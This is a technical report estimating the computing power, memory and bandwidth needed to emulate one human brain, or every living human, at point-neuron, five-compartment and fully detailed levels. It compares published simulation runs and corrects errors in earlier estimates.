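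They did measure the speed of a smaller and more realistic model, which covers 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs, so real time would take about 480. At the same number of GPUs per synapse, a network with 10^14 synapses would need about 2 million. Each V100 has a peak of about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the total would be 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is close to the Fudan result for the same number of synapses, although it extrapolates to a network more than 4,000 times larger than the one measured.

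The four showcase projects in NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (June 2026) do not include a full run on JUPITER. The brain project among them is an AI model trained on images of 21 post-mortem brains. In Future Timeline's *Human brain-scale simulations move a step closer* (2026), Jülich researcher Markus Diesmann says a large model would let neuroscientists combine ideas they have so far tested separately and check whether they are consistent. This use does not require a copy of any particular person's brain.

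### 100 trillion synapses on LineShine

Another group, Feng and colleagues, has since simulated the same number of synapses, 100 trillion, along with 86 billion neurons, on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine entered the TOP500 world ranking in first place in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026) and was still first in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

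The brain simulation sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It behaves like a standard benchmark that depends on irregular access to memory. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives about 1% of peak for that benchmark and about 80% for one made up of dense, orderly arithmetic.

The core of the run took about 2,930 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain activity it covered, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown. The machine performed roughly 7 × 10^19 operations in that time. Simulating a brain in real time would therefore need a sustained 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the run covered one second of activity, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

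Like Izhikevich's program, CerebroSim can regenerate synapses instead of storing them. It feeds the identity of the firing neuron and a fixed seed into a random-number generator, which returns the same targets, strengths and delays every time. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the synapses are random and never change. No short seed would reproduce a real person's synapses, so an emulation would have to store them individually.

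### The runs compared

The table shows each run converted to real time and then scaled to 10^15 synapses, the number used in many of the paper estimates. It also includes a run that Lu and colleagues list among earlier large ones, a simulated sheet of cortex on Japan's K computer. That network had 6 billion neurons and used 63,504 nodes, each with an assumed peak of 1.28 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

| Run | Synapses | Slowdown | Peak FLOP/s for real time | Scaled to 10^15 synapses | World total at 10^15 synapses |
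|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^15 | 4.3 million | 7.0 × 10^17 | 7.0 × 10^17 | 5.8 × 10^27 |
| K computer, cortical sheet | 2.45 × 10^13 | 322 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 8.9 × 10^29 |
| Fudan, 7 spikes per second | 4.78 × 10^13 | 65 | 8.2 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
| Fudan, 30 spikes per second | 4.78 × 10^13 | 118.8 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| Jülich, macaque visual areas | 2.42 × 10^10 | 15 | 6.7 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^30 |

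The last four rows agree within a factor of three, even though the simulations used different machines and software. A human brain probably has a few hundred trillion synapses. At 3 × 10^14 synapses, those rows imply 3 × 10^19 to 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s per brain and 3 × 10^29 to 8 × 10^29 FLOP/s for every living human combined.

Some of this agreement is luck, because different software or network designs can evidently shift the result by an order of magnitude on the same computer. An earlier K computer run in Lu and colleagues' list took 2,481 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 11.1 trillion synapses. It used about 22 times as much hardware time per synapse as the cortical sheet did. The table leaves out the mouse cortex in RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) because its neurons are modeled in far more detail.

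Izhikevich's figure is at least 150 times lower than the others, probably in part because his processors ran for 50 days, so exchanging spikes hardly delayed them. Each processor also had much less arithmetic capacity than a modern GPU, so less capacity could sit idle. Multiplying his hardware by 4.3 million to reach real time assumes that communication delays would remain negligible across 117 million processors, which is hard to believe. The faster runs are therefore a better guide to the hardware needed for real-time simulation.

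### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers are meant to avoid these delays by using circuits designed around neurons and spikes. Popular Science (2013) reported that one of them, Neurogrid, ran about a million neurons in real time on 16 chips of 65,000 neurons each. Matching the neuron count of one human brain would take 1.3 million such chips, and matching that of every living human would take 1.1 × 10^16. Neurogrid's neurons are analogue circuits, so FLOP/s is not a natural measure of what it does.

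Newer machines simulate many more neurons. Darwin Monkey, built by Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab, simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses, according to *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025). At two billion neurons per machine, 43 machines would match the human brain's neuron count, though not necessarily its synapse count.

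A common test simulates less than a square millimetre of cortex. In EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, Diesmann says that researchers cut the energy needed to run it by a factor of 100 in five years. But a patch that small has few of the long-range connections that slow down whole-brain simulations. Lu and colleagues expect those connections to challenge neuromorphic machines too, even with enough chips to hold all the neurons.

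## Neurons with five compartments: about 10^19 FLOP/s per person

A point neuron has a single voltage for the whole cell. The "moderately complex" scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues instead divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and includes synapses that weaken with use and then recover. It needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s per person, or 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP/s for everyone alive. Nearly all of that arithmetic updates synapses that have received no spike. A program that skips these updates needs roughly 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s per person, depending mostly on how it handles learning. Memory then becomes the harder requirement, at 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes) per brain.

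### Five voltages and fifteen gates

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952, after measuring currents in the giant nerve fibre of a squid. It calculates the voltage V from the currents crossing the membrane:

**C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)**

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each is a conductance g multiplied by the distance between V and the voltage E at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each gate follows an equation of the same form:

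**dm/dt = α_m(V) × (1 − m) − β_m(V) × m**

α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open ones close, and both depend on the voltage V. When V rises, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which pushes V up further. A moment later, h falls and the sodium channels shut, while n rises and potassium flows out, so V drops back. The equations therefore produce the whole spike without the threshold and reset that simpler models need.

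Each compartment needs one extra term per neighbour, g_c × (V_neighbour − V), for the current that flows between them. Five compartments with four variables each make 20 variables per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith's view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations. Such a model can represent a dendrite that reacts strongly when several inputs arrive together, or a spike that travels back from the cell body into the dendrites.

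### Synapses that tire

The scenario's synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram. A synapse has a limited resource, roughly its stock of transmitter ready for release. The variable x is the fraction of the stock available, u is the share of it that a spike releases, and I is the resulting current in the receiving cell. In one common form, the variables drift back to their resting values between spikes:

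**du/dt = (U − u)/τ_f; dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_r; dI/dt = −I/τ_s**

When a spike arrives, the program makes three changes in order:

**u ← u + U(1 − u); I ← I + A × u × x; x ← x − u × x**

A is the synapse's long-term strength. If u stayed at 0.5, three spikes in quick succession would deliver 50%, 25% and 12.5% of A, because each one uses up half of what is left. A synapse with a small U can instead grow stronger over a short burst, because u rises faster than x falls. These effects fade within seconds, and A stays constant.

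A program can add up the currents I for each neuron, as it can with simple linear synapses. But it has to store u and x for each synapse, because they depend on that synapse's recent history.

### Rebuilding 1.4 × 10^19

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, released the datasets behind their estimates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the two relevant figures from them: 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s for a five-compartment neuron and 8.0 × 10^4 FLOP/s for a synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is:

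**Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s**
**Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s**
**Total: 1.39 × 10^19 FLOP/s**

Synapses take 98% of it. Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

The model advances in steps of 0.1 ms, or 10,000 a second, so a synapse takes 8 operations per step and a compartment takes 69. The 8 matches a count of the synapse's updates, in which u takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, x takes the same three, and I takes a multiplication and a subtraction.

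The figure of 69 operations per compartment step looks low. The six rates α and β each normally contain an exponential, and the count comes to roughly 69 only if each exponential counts as one operation. Computing an exponential usually takes 10 to 20 operations, which would raise the neurons' share to between 5 × 10^17 and 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's older count of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also gives 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Looking the values up in a stored table would avoid some of the arithmetic. Counting the exponentials differently changes the total by less than 4% here, but it matters much more once the synapses require less computation.

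The number of synapses matters more. 170 trillion is barely above the 164 trillion counted in the neocortex alone. With 300 trillion synapses, the total would be 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s per brain, and with 10^15 it would be 8 × 10^19. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that researchers have studied the computing cost of synapse models much less than that of neuron models.

### The simpler scenario

For their "simplified lower-bound" scenario, Zanichelli and colleagues combine leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses. After a spike at time zero, the effect of such a synapse grows and then fades in proportion to (t/τ) × e^(−t/τ), with a peak at t = τ. A program can produce this curve with two variables and about four operations per step. Updating every synapse every 0.1 ms then takes:

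**1.7 × 10^14 × 4 × 10^4 = 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

The simple neurons add only 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per person, at 40 operations per millisecond each. The world total is 5.6 × 10^28 FLOP/s, about half the total in the five-compartment scenario. Five-compartment neurons need 86 times as much compute as simple ones, but the increase is small compared with the compute the synapses need.

The simpler scenario can produce the same mathematical result with about a thousand times less computation. Alpha-function synapses are linear, so those with the same τ can share one pair of variables per neuron. With synapses merged this way, the simulation needs about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s per person at one spike per neuron per second, or 5.8 × 10^25 for everyone.

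Event-driven synapses, which update only when a spike arrives, could cut the five-compartment total for a human brain by a factor of at most 47, based on the repository figures. The neurons still have to advance at every step, which would take 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s even if the synapses needed no compute. Zanichelli and colleagues report that event-driven synapses also cut the five-compartment total by several orders of magnitude, which the repository figures do not support for a human brain.

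### Checking the LessWrong estimate

The LessWrong post estimates 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s per brain. Its detailed accounting is in an appendix labelled as the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the author describes its numbers as rough, so they are worth checking step by step.

The post doubles 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to allow for long-term plasticity and rounds the result to 3 × 10^19. It then divides by 10 to 50 for event-driven synapses and by 2 for 16-bit numbers. This gives 3 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18, and the post rounds the upper figure down to 10^18.

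The event-driven step is sound in principle because u, x and I approach their resting values exponentially between spikes, so a program can compute their values directly when the next spike arrives. The appendix counts about 25 operations to update each of the three variables and 18 for the rest, which it rounds to 100 operations per spike. At one spike per second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. All the synapses together need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Including the neurons brings the total to 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a reduction by a factor of 44.

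The range of 10 to 50 is less well supported. Its upper end exceeds the maximum possible saving of 47. Its lower end allows for delays, because GPUs handle scattered memory poorly and have to wait for messages from one another. In the appendix, the first penalty is about a factor of three on the synapses, based on single-GPU tests, and the second is a guess. Both add waiting time rather than arithmetic, so the resulting "effective" FLOP/s mixes operations performed with time lost.

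Dividing the doubled total by a speedup calculated for the original total is also a problem, because it doubles the compute for the neurons even though long-term plasticity changes the synapses.

The division by two for 16-bit numbers is a mistake. Shorter numbers let a chip perform more operations per second, but the model still needs the same number of operations. The appendix also uses the chip's higher 16-bit speed to work out how many chips the arithmetic needs, so it counts the benefit twice. Without the double counting, its central case needs about 9,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for arithmetic instead of 5,000. The halving happens to cancel the mistaken doubling of the neurons, so the post's range is close to what a direct sum gives.

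The 16-bit numbers that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for their FLOP/s estimates may also be too imprecise, since they hold only about three decimal digits. If a synapse has x = 0.5 and recovers with a time constant of 800 ms, one 0.1 ms step should raise x by 0.00006, but the next 16-bit number above 0.5 is 0.0005 higher. With ordinary rounding, x would stay at 0.5 and the synapse would never recover. A clock-driven program would need more digits or a special method of rounding, while an event-driven one largely avoids the problem because it takes longer steps.

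### What learning adds

Neither of the 2025 scenarios includes long-term plasticity. According to a guess in the LessWrong post, an emulation with fixed synaptic strengths might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

Plasticity rules that act only when spikes occur take as little compute here as in simpler networks. At one spike per second, spike-timing-dependent plasticity takes 1.7 × 10^14 events per second × 100 operations per event = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Some slower processes, such as the growth and loss of synapses, need updating only once a second or less often and add little compute.

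Tracking calcium could take much more compute. In some models, the calcium level inside a synapse determines whether it strengthens or weakens. The appendix estimates that updating this level at each 0.1 ms step would add about 8 operations per synapse per step, as many as the Tsodyks-Markram model itself. Updating it 100 times a second instead would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and 1,000 times a second, 1.4 × 10^18. The slower rate can follow calcium's decay over 10 to 100 ms, but only the faster one captures its rise, which takes about a millisecond.

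The table adds up the parts at one spike per neuron per second, without any allowance for delays.

| Five-compartment model | FLOP/s per brain | World total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated every 0.1 ms | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Event-driven synapses | 3.1 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| The same, with spike-timing plasticity | 3.3 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| The same, with calcium updated 100 times a second | 4.7 × 10^17 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
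| The same, with calcium updated 1,000 times a second | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

Counting exponentials in full would add between 2 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s to every row. That would raise the second row to between 5 × 10^17 and 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s and hardly affect the first.

The larger uncertainty is whether these rules are right. Researchers have fitted plasticity models to particular laboratory protocols, and nobody knows how well they describe a brain in ordinary use. The LessWrong post points out that sleep loss and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory through molecular processes that such models leave out. It suggests that slightly wrong rules might make an emulation differ from the original person over time, much as long-term medication changes someone. If correct rules require tracking those molecules, the compute needed would be that of a much more detailed kind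 of model.

### Neuromodulators and glia

Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators. The neuromodulators include hundreds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules such as oxytocin, which affects bonding between mothers and newborns. Neuropeptides can act for much longer than ordinary transmitters because the brain has no dedicated mechanism for clearing them away. A model could represent neuromodulators as slowly changing concentrations shared by many cells, which would take little computing power. But modellers would also need to know how each one alters each type of neuron, and this is mostly unknown.

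The brain has roughly as many glial cells as neurons. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a five-compartment neuron, they would add about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 2% of the clock-driven total, but it would nearly double the event-driven one. Nobody has established how much glial detail an emulation needs.

### Holding one brain in memory

An event-driven program can leave an idle synapse alone, but it still has to store it. The LessWrong post allows 16 bytes per synapse, enough for three 32-bit numbers and a label for the receiving neuron:

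**1.7 × 10^14 × 16 = 2.7 × 10^15 bytes, or 2.7 petabytes**

This falls within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human brain in their web edition. The neurons' 20 variables add only 0.007 petabytes. Sixteen bytes per synapse is barely enough for u, x and A if the program adds up currents by neuron. Synapses would have to share their values of U and the time constants, or use more than 16 bytes each.

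Simulating plasticity roughly doubles the memory requirement to 5.4 petabytes, because each synapse also needs a record of recent spikes, its calcium level and similar variables. Storing the original three numbers in 16 bits each saves 6 bytes per synapse and reduces the total to 4.4 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this would take 55,000 of them.

The post's own range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The upper end assumes that the plasticity variables also shrink, even though the appendix says they may need full precision. The lower figures depend on deleting weak synapses, perhaps as many as 90% of them. No one has tested this in a detailed brain model, and later learning might have strengthened some of the deleted synapses.

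### Moving the data

Reading the synapses can be harder than storing them. If a program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every 0.1 ms step, the traffic is:

**1.7 × 10^14 × 16 × 10^4 = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second**

That is 27 exabytes of reads a second, not counting writes. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so reading the data would take 9 million of them. The arithmetic alone would take about 209,000, at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip, which is the H100's speed on ordinary calculations. Its much higher advertised speeds come from circuits for multiplying dense matrices, which are of little use for scattered synapses.

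The post reduces the 9 million to between 400,000 and 1 million, mainly by assuming a tenfold saving from reusing data already on the chip. It does not explain the saving, but spikes often take a millisecond or more to reach their targets, so a program could load a synapse once and advance it ten steps before any new spike could affect it.

Event-driven synapses cut the traffic far more, to 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second if neurons spike once per second and reading and rewriting a synapse moves 64 bytes. The post concludes that bandwidth is then no longer the limit, but the margin is small. Forty thousand H100s can move at most 1.2 × 10^17 bytes per second, and perhaps 10% to 30% of that when the data are scattered, or 1.2 × 10^16 to 3.6 × 10^16. That is just enough at one spike per second and probably too little at four.

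The chips must also stay synchronized. According to the post, 20,000 H100s could finish each step's neuron arithmetic in about 11 microseconds, well within the 100 available, and an emulation might run at up to five times normal speed. Existing simulations give little support for this. The Fudan University run took 65 seconds per simulated second, or about 65 milliseconds for each 1 ms step, with much simpler neurons and fewer synapses. A real-time five-compartment model would have to complete each step in 100 microseconds, 650 times faster. Scaling the recent large runs to 170 trillion synapses implies that real time would require a peak of 2 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, while 40,000 H100s have less than 3 × 10^18.

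Better software could close some of the gap, but hardware trends have been widening it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. At those rates, processing speed grows about 240-fold in a decade, memory bandwidth 10-fold and link speed 5-fold. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for two brains without plasticity, but only about an eighth of the FLOP/s that one such brain would need in the clock-driven version.

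Michael Andregg, whose company Fathom Radiant is developing optical computers, argues that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, he prices networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. If each of a brain's 1.7 × 10^14 spike deliveries per second crossed the network as an eight-byte message, one brain would need 1.1 × 10^7 gigabits per second, or about $110 million of equipment. Bundling messages that go to the same chip would reduce this cost.

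### Memory for everyone

At 2.7 petabytes per brain, emulating 8.3 billion people takes 2.2 × 10^25 bytes, or 4.5 × 10^25 with plasticity at full precision. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10^22 bytes) for the world's total digital storage in 2025. Emulating everyone without long-term learning would take about 1,400 times that much. It would also have to be fast memory, whereas most of the world's data is on disks and tapes.

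Reading every synapse at every time step would move 2.3 × 10^29 bytes a second worldwide. Event-driven synapses would reduce this to about 9 × 10^25 bytes a second.

Sharing data between emulations would save little of this memory. Everyone's neurons could use the same equations, and perhaps the same table of cell types, but most of the storage holds connections and their strengths, which differ from person to person. The LessWrong post estimates that describing a synapse, without simulating it, takes about 100 bits. That comes to 2 petabytes per brain and 1.8 × 10^25 bytes for everyone.

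## Neurons in full electrical detail: about 10^22 FLOP/s per person

A fully detailed model follows the voltage along every branch of a neuron and may need thousands of compartments per cell, whereas five are enough to separate a dendrite from the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this takes 10^22 FLOP/s per brain, or 8.3 × 10^31 FLOP/s for everyone alive. A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex, scaled up to the human number of neurons, comes within a factor of five of the per-brain figure, though partly by luck. Nobody knows whether an emulation needs this much detail. Small neural networks trained to imitate a detailed neuron can reproduce its spikes with thousands of times less arithmetic, but they lose some of what happens inside the cell.

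### From branches to compartments

Electrically, a dendrite is a leaky cable. If a synapse holds the voltage at one point V₀ above rest, the disturbance shrinks with the distance x along the branch:

**V(x) = V₀ × e^(−x/λ), where λ = √((d/4) × R_M/R_A)**

The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to 37% of its starting value. It depends on the branch's diameter d, the membrane's resistance R_M to leaks, and the resistance R_A of the fluid inside. A branch with a quarter of the diameter has half the length constant, so voltage falls off over a shorter distance in thin branches.

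Dendrites also have ion channels that respond to voltage. Several inputs that arrive together on one branch can open enough of these channels to set off a local spike, while the same inputs scattered over the cell might not. In *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) modelled a large type of neuron whose dendrites reach through all six layers of the cortex. They used recordings from the cell bodies and dendrites of adult rats to set the density of each type of channel. Earlier models had not faithfully reproduced both the ordinary spikes near the cell body and the dendrites' own activity, which includes calcium spikes and spikes that travel back from the cell body.

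A compartment has only one voltage, so it must be short enough for the real voltage to be nearly constant along it. Sandberg and Bostrom give a common guideline that compartments should be a tenth to a twentieth of the length constant. With a length constant of 2 mm, compartments would be 100 to 200 micrometres long, and a steady voltage would fall by 5% to 10% from one to the next. But heavily branched neurons fork at much shorter intervals, so their compartments must be about 10 micrometres long or less.

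Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses in the brain as a rough estimate of the number of compartments. With 10^11 neurons and 10^4 synapses per neuron, this gives 10^15 compartments, which is probably too many. Ten thousand compartments of 10 micrometres each would cover 10 cm of branches per neuron, but most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have only a few short dendrites. If the brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, the same rule gives only a few hundred trillion compartments.

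Electric fields in the fluid between cells may also affect neurons. A model could include them by dividing the whole brain into small cubes. Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.4 × 10^18 cubes with sides of 10 micrometres, but this is a million times too high. Their formula divides the brain's volume, 1.4 × 10^-3 cubic metres, by the volume of a cube, 10^-15 cubic metres, which gives 1.4 × 10^12. The published number would require cubes 0.1 micrometres across. With 10-micrometre cubes, the model would have about 700 compartments for every cube, so the fields would add little to the total.

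### Rebuilding the estimate

Ion channels open in about 0.1 ms, so the model takes 10^4 steps per second. The calculation for level 5, electrophysiology, is then:

**10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps per second = 10^22 FLOP/s**

The 2008 table lists 10^3 operations per *millisecond* for each compartment, which would give 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^21 FLOP/s, not the published 10^22. Getting 10^22 requires 10^3 operations per 0.1 ms *step*. Sandberg and Bostrom probably meant this, because the rows for finer levels use the same 10^3 as the number of operations per step.

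Either figure can be defended. Izhikevich counts 1,200 operations per millisecond for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, or 120 per step, so the lower figure suits compartments with only the two kinds of voltage-gated channel in the original squid model. The higher figure, 1,000 operations per step, is about eight times Izhikevich's count, which is reasonable for neurons with a dozen or more kinds of channel. The world total is 8.3 × 10^30 FLOP/s at the lower figure and 8.3 × 10^31 at the higher.

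These models treat all the channels of one kind in a compartment as a population and calculate what fraction is open. Sandberg and Bostrom think that following individual channels and enzymes would require time steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter. Even if the number of elements to update stayed the same, the shorter steps would raise the requirement to between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP/s per brain.

### The much lower figure in the same report

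Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix includes a second estimate for detailed neurons, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is almost 10,000 times lower. It appears in the last row of a table of other people's estimates, with no author listed. The estimate assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, all running the basic Hodgkin-Huxley equations at "1200 FLOPS each".

This treats Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The correct calculation is:

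**10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 × 1,000 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s**

For everyone alive, the correction raises the total from 1.0 × 10^28 to 1.0 × 10^31 FLOP/s. The paper's main text has the right unit, and a footnote there says that going from one compartment to many increases the compute a neuron needs by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. The uncorrected figure is also implausibly low, because it would mean that ten thousand compartments per neuron need less compute than the clock-driven scenario with five, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s per person.

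The memory figure in the same row is wrong by much more. Each compartment has four variables and ten parameters, stored in one byte each:

**10^15 × 14 × 8 = 1.12 × 10^17 bits**

The table gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits per brain, exactly 10^11 times the corrected figure of 14 petabytes. The assumed number of neurons is also 10^11, so someone probably multiplied by it twice. The corrected total for everyone is 1.2 × 10^26 bytes. These corrected figures use one byte per number, which can distinguish only 256 values and is very coarse for a voltage that changes slightly at each step. With four-byte numbers, one brain would need 56 petabytes.

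### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest recent test of this kind of model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and their colleagues used a program called Neulite to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the summary in Neulite's *Publication*. The Allen Institute led the project with Japan's University of Electro-Communications and supplied data on cell types and connections for the model's 86 brain regions.

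The model represented each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire. It also tracked calcium inside the cells and had 15 kinds of ion channel, according to the University of Electro-Communications' press release *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025).

The full-scale run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, or 92% of the machine. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Arkhipov said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. For example, *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of mouse motor cortex that took about two hours per simulated second. The model had 10,073 neurons, some with more than 700 compartments.

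However, the dendrites in the Fugaku model were simpler than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning that their main ion channels are around the cell body. The dendrites are realistically shaped, but a short artificial axon replaces the real one. In the Allen Institute's perisomatic models, only the cell body has active channels, according to *Responses in fast-spiking interneuron firing rates to parameter variations*. Voltage can spread and fade along such dendrites, but they cannot produce their own spikes.

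The institute had fitted models of this general kind to individual cells. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* (Gouwens, Berg and colleagues, 2018) used the shapes of 170 mouse neurons and recordings from their cell bodies. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate models and keeps the best, adjusted the channel densities until each model's electrical behaviour matched the recordings. Recordings from the cell body alone provide little information about what individual branches do.

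The simulation also had no plasticity or neuromodulators and only rudimentary sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

### From a mouse cortex to a human brain

Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku run performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the machine kept up that rate for 32 seconds, each simulated second took 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, the total is:

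**8.6 × 10^10 × 2.6 × 10^10 = 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s**

Emulating everyone alive would take 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP/s. Scaling by synapses instead gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s per brain if a brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses, and 9.0 × 10^21 if it has 10^15, which is very close to the 2008 estimate.

The two figures are close, but the models behind them differ greatly. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, while the neurons in the Fugaku run had hundreds. If they had 300, for example, the run performed about 9 × 10^7 operations per compartment in each simulated second, nine times the 2008 assumption. Shorter time steps or program overhead could explain the difference. Modeling channels in the dendrites would require more computation. Scaling by neuron count, however, pushes the estimate too high because it treats a cerebellar granule cell as needing as much computation as a cortical cell.

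The hardware requirement is even larger, because the run used less than 2% of the speed that Fugaku reaches on the standard ranking benchmark. Simulating a human brain in real time would take about 280,000 Fugakus, with a combined benchmark speed of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. For 8.3 billion people, the total is 1.0 × 10^33 FLOP/s. A single Fugaku with enough memory would take a little over three days to simulate one second of human brain activity. Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. At the same speed per neuron, each simulated second would take more than five hours.

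Sandberg and Bostrom describe two older simulations that allow a comparison. One, published in 2000, joined 16 Purkinje cells (large cerebellar neurons) of 4,500 compartments each to 244,000 granule cells. The other, from 2006, had 22 million neurons with six compartments each. Sandberg and Bostrom give 0.3 and 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, but these figures divide the computer's speed by the number of neurons without accounting for the simulations running slower than real time. Running them in real time would take 1.4 and 3.1 billion FLOP/s per neuron. The table assumes one compartment per granule cell and 300 per Fugaku neuron.

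| Run | Compartments | Slowdown | Machine FLOP/s for real time | One brain, scaled by neurons | One brain with 10^15 compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar network, 2000 | 3.2 × 10^5 | 4,500 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Cortical network, 2006 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 5,942 | 6.8 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 32 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

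The results differ by a factor of 1,000 when scaled by neurons, but only by a factor of nine when scaled by compartments. The number of compartments evidently matters more than the number of neurons, although most of the computation in the 2006 run was for synapses. If a human brain needs 10^15 compartments, software this efficient would require hardware capable of 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s per person, and 4 × 10^33 to 4 × 10^34 FLOP/s for everyone.

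### Whether the detail matters

The argument for modeling dendrites in detail is that point neurons leave out nonlinear interactions. The Allen Institute has also built "all-active" neuron models, which have voltage-gated channels in the dendrites. According to *Morphological variability may limit single-cell specificity to electric field stimulation*, it did so because those channels matter to how cortical neurons turn inputs into outputs.

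This shows that dendritic channels affect individual cells, but not that an emulation needs thousands of compartments to represent them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review which found that models with a few compartments could perform most computations of known biological relevance, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites. The dispute is about that processing, so the review does little to settle it.

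In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated a less than 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. But his estimate concerns performance on tasks, so an emulation might need more.

One direct test would be to start with the most detailed model available, simplify it in stages, and see when its behaviour changes. Sandberg and Bostrom propose using the detailed model as a "gold standard". Zanichelli and colleagues would begin with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers could measure structure, activity and molecules in the same animal. Results from an insect might not apply to a human pyramidal cell, whose dendrites are far larger.

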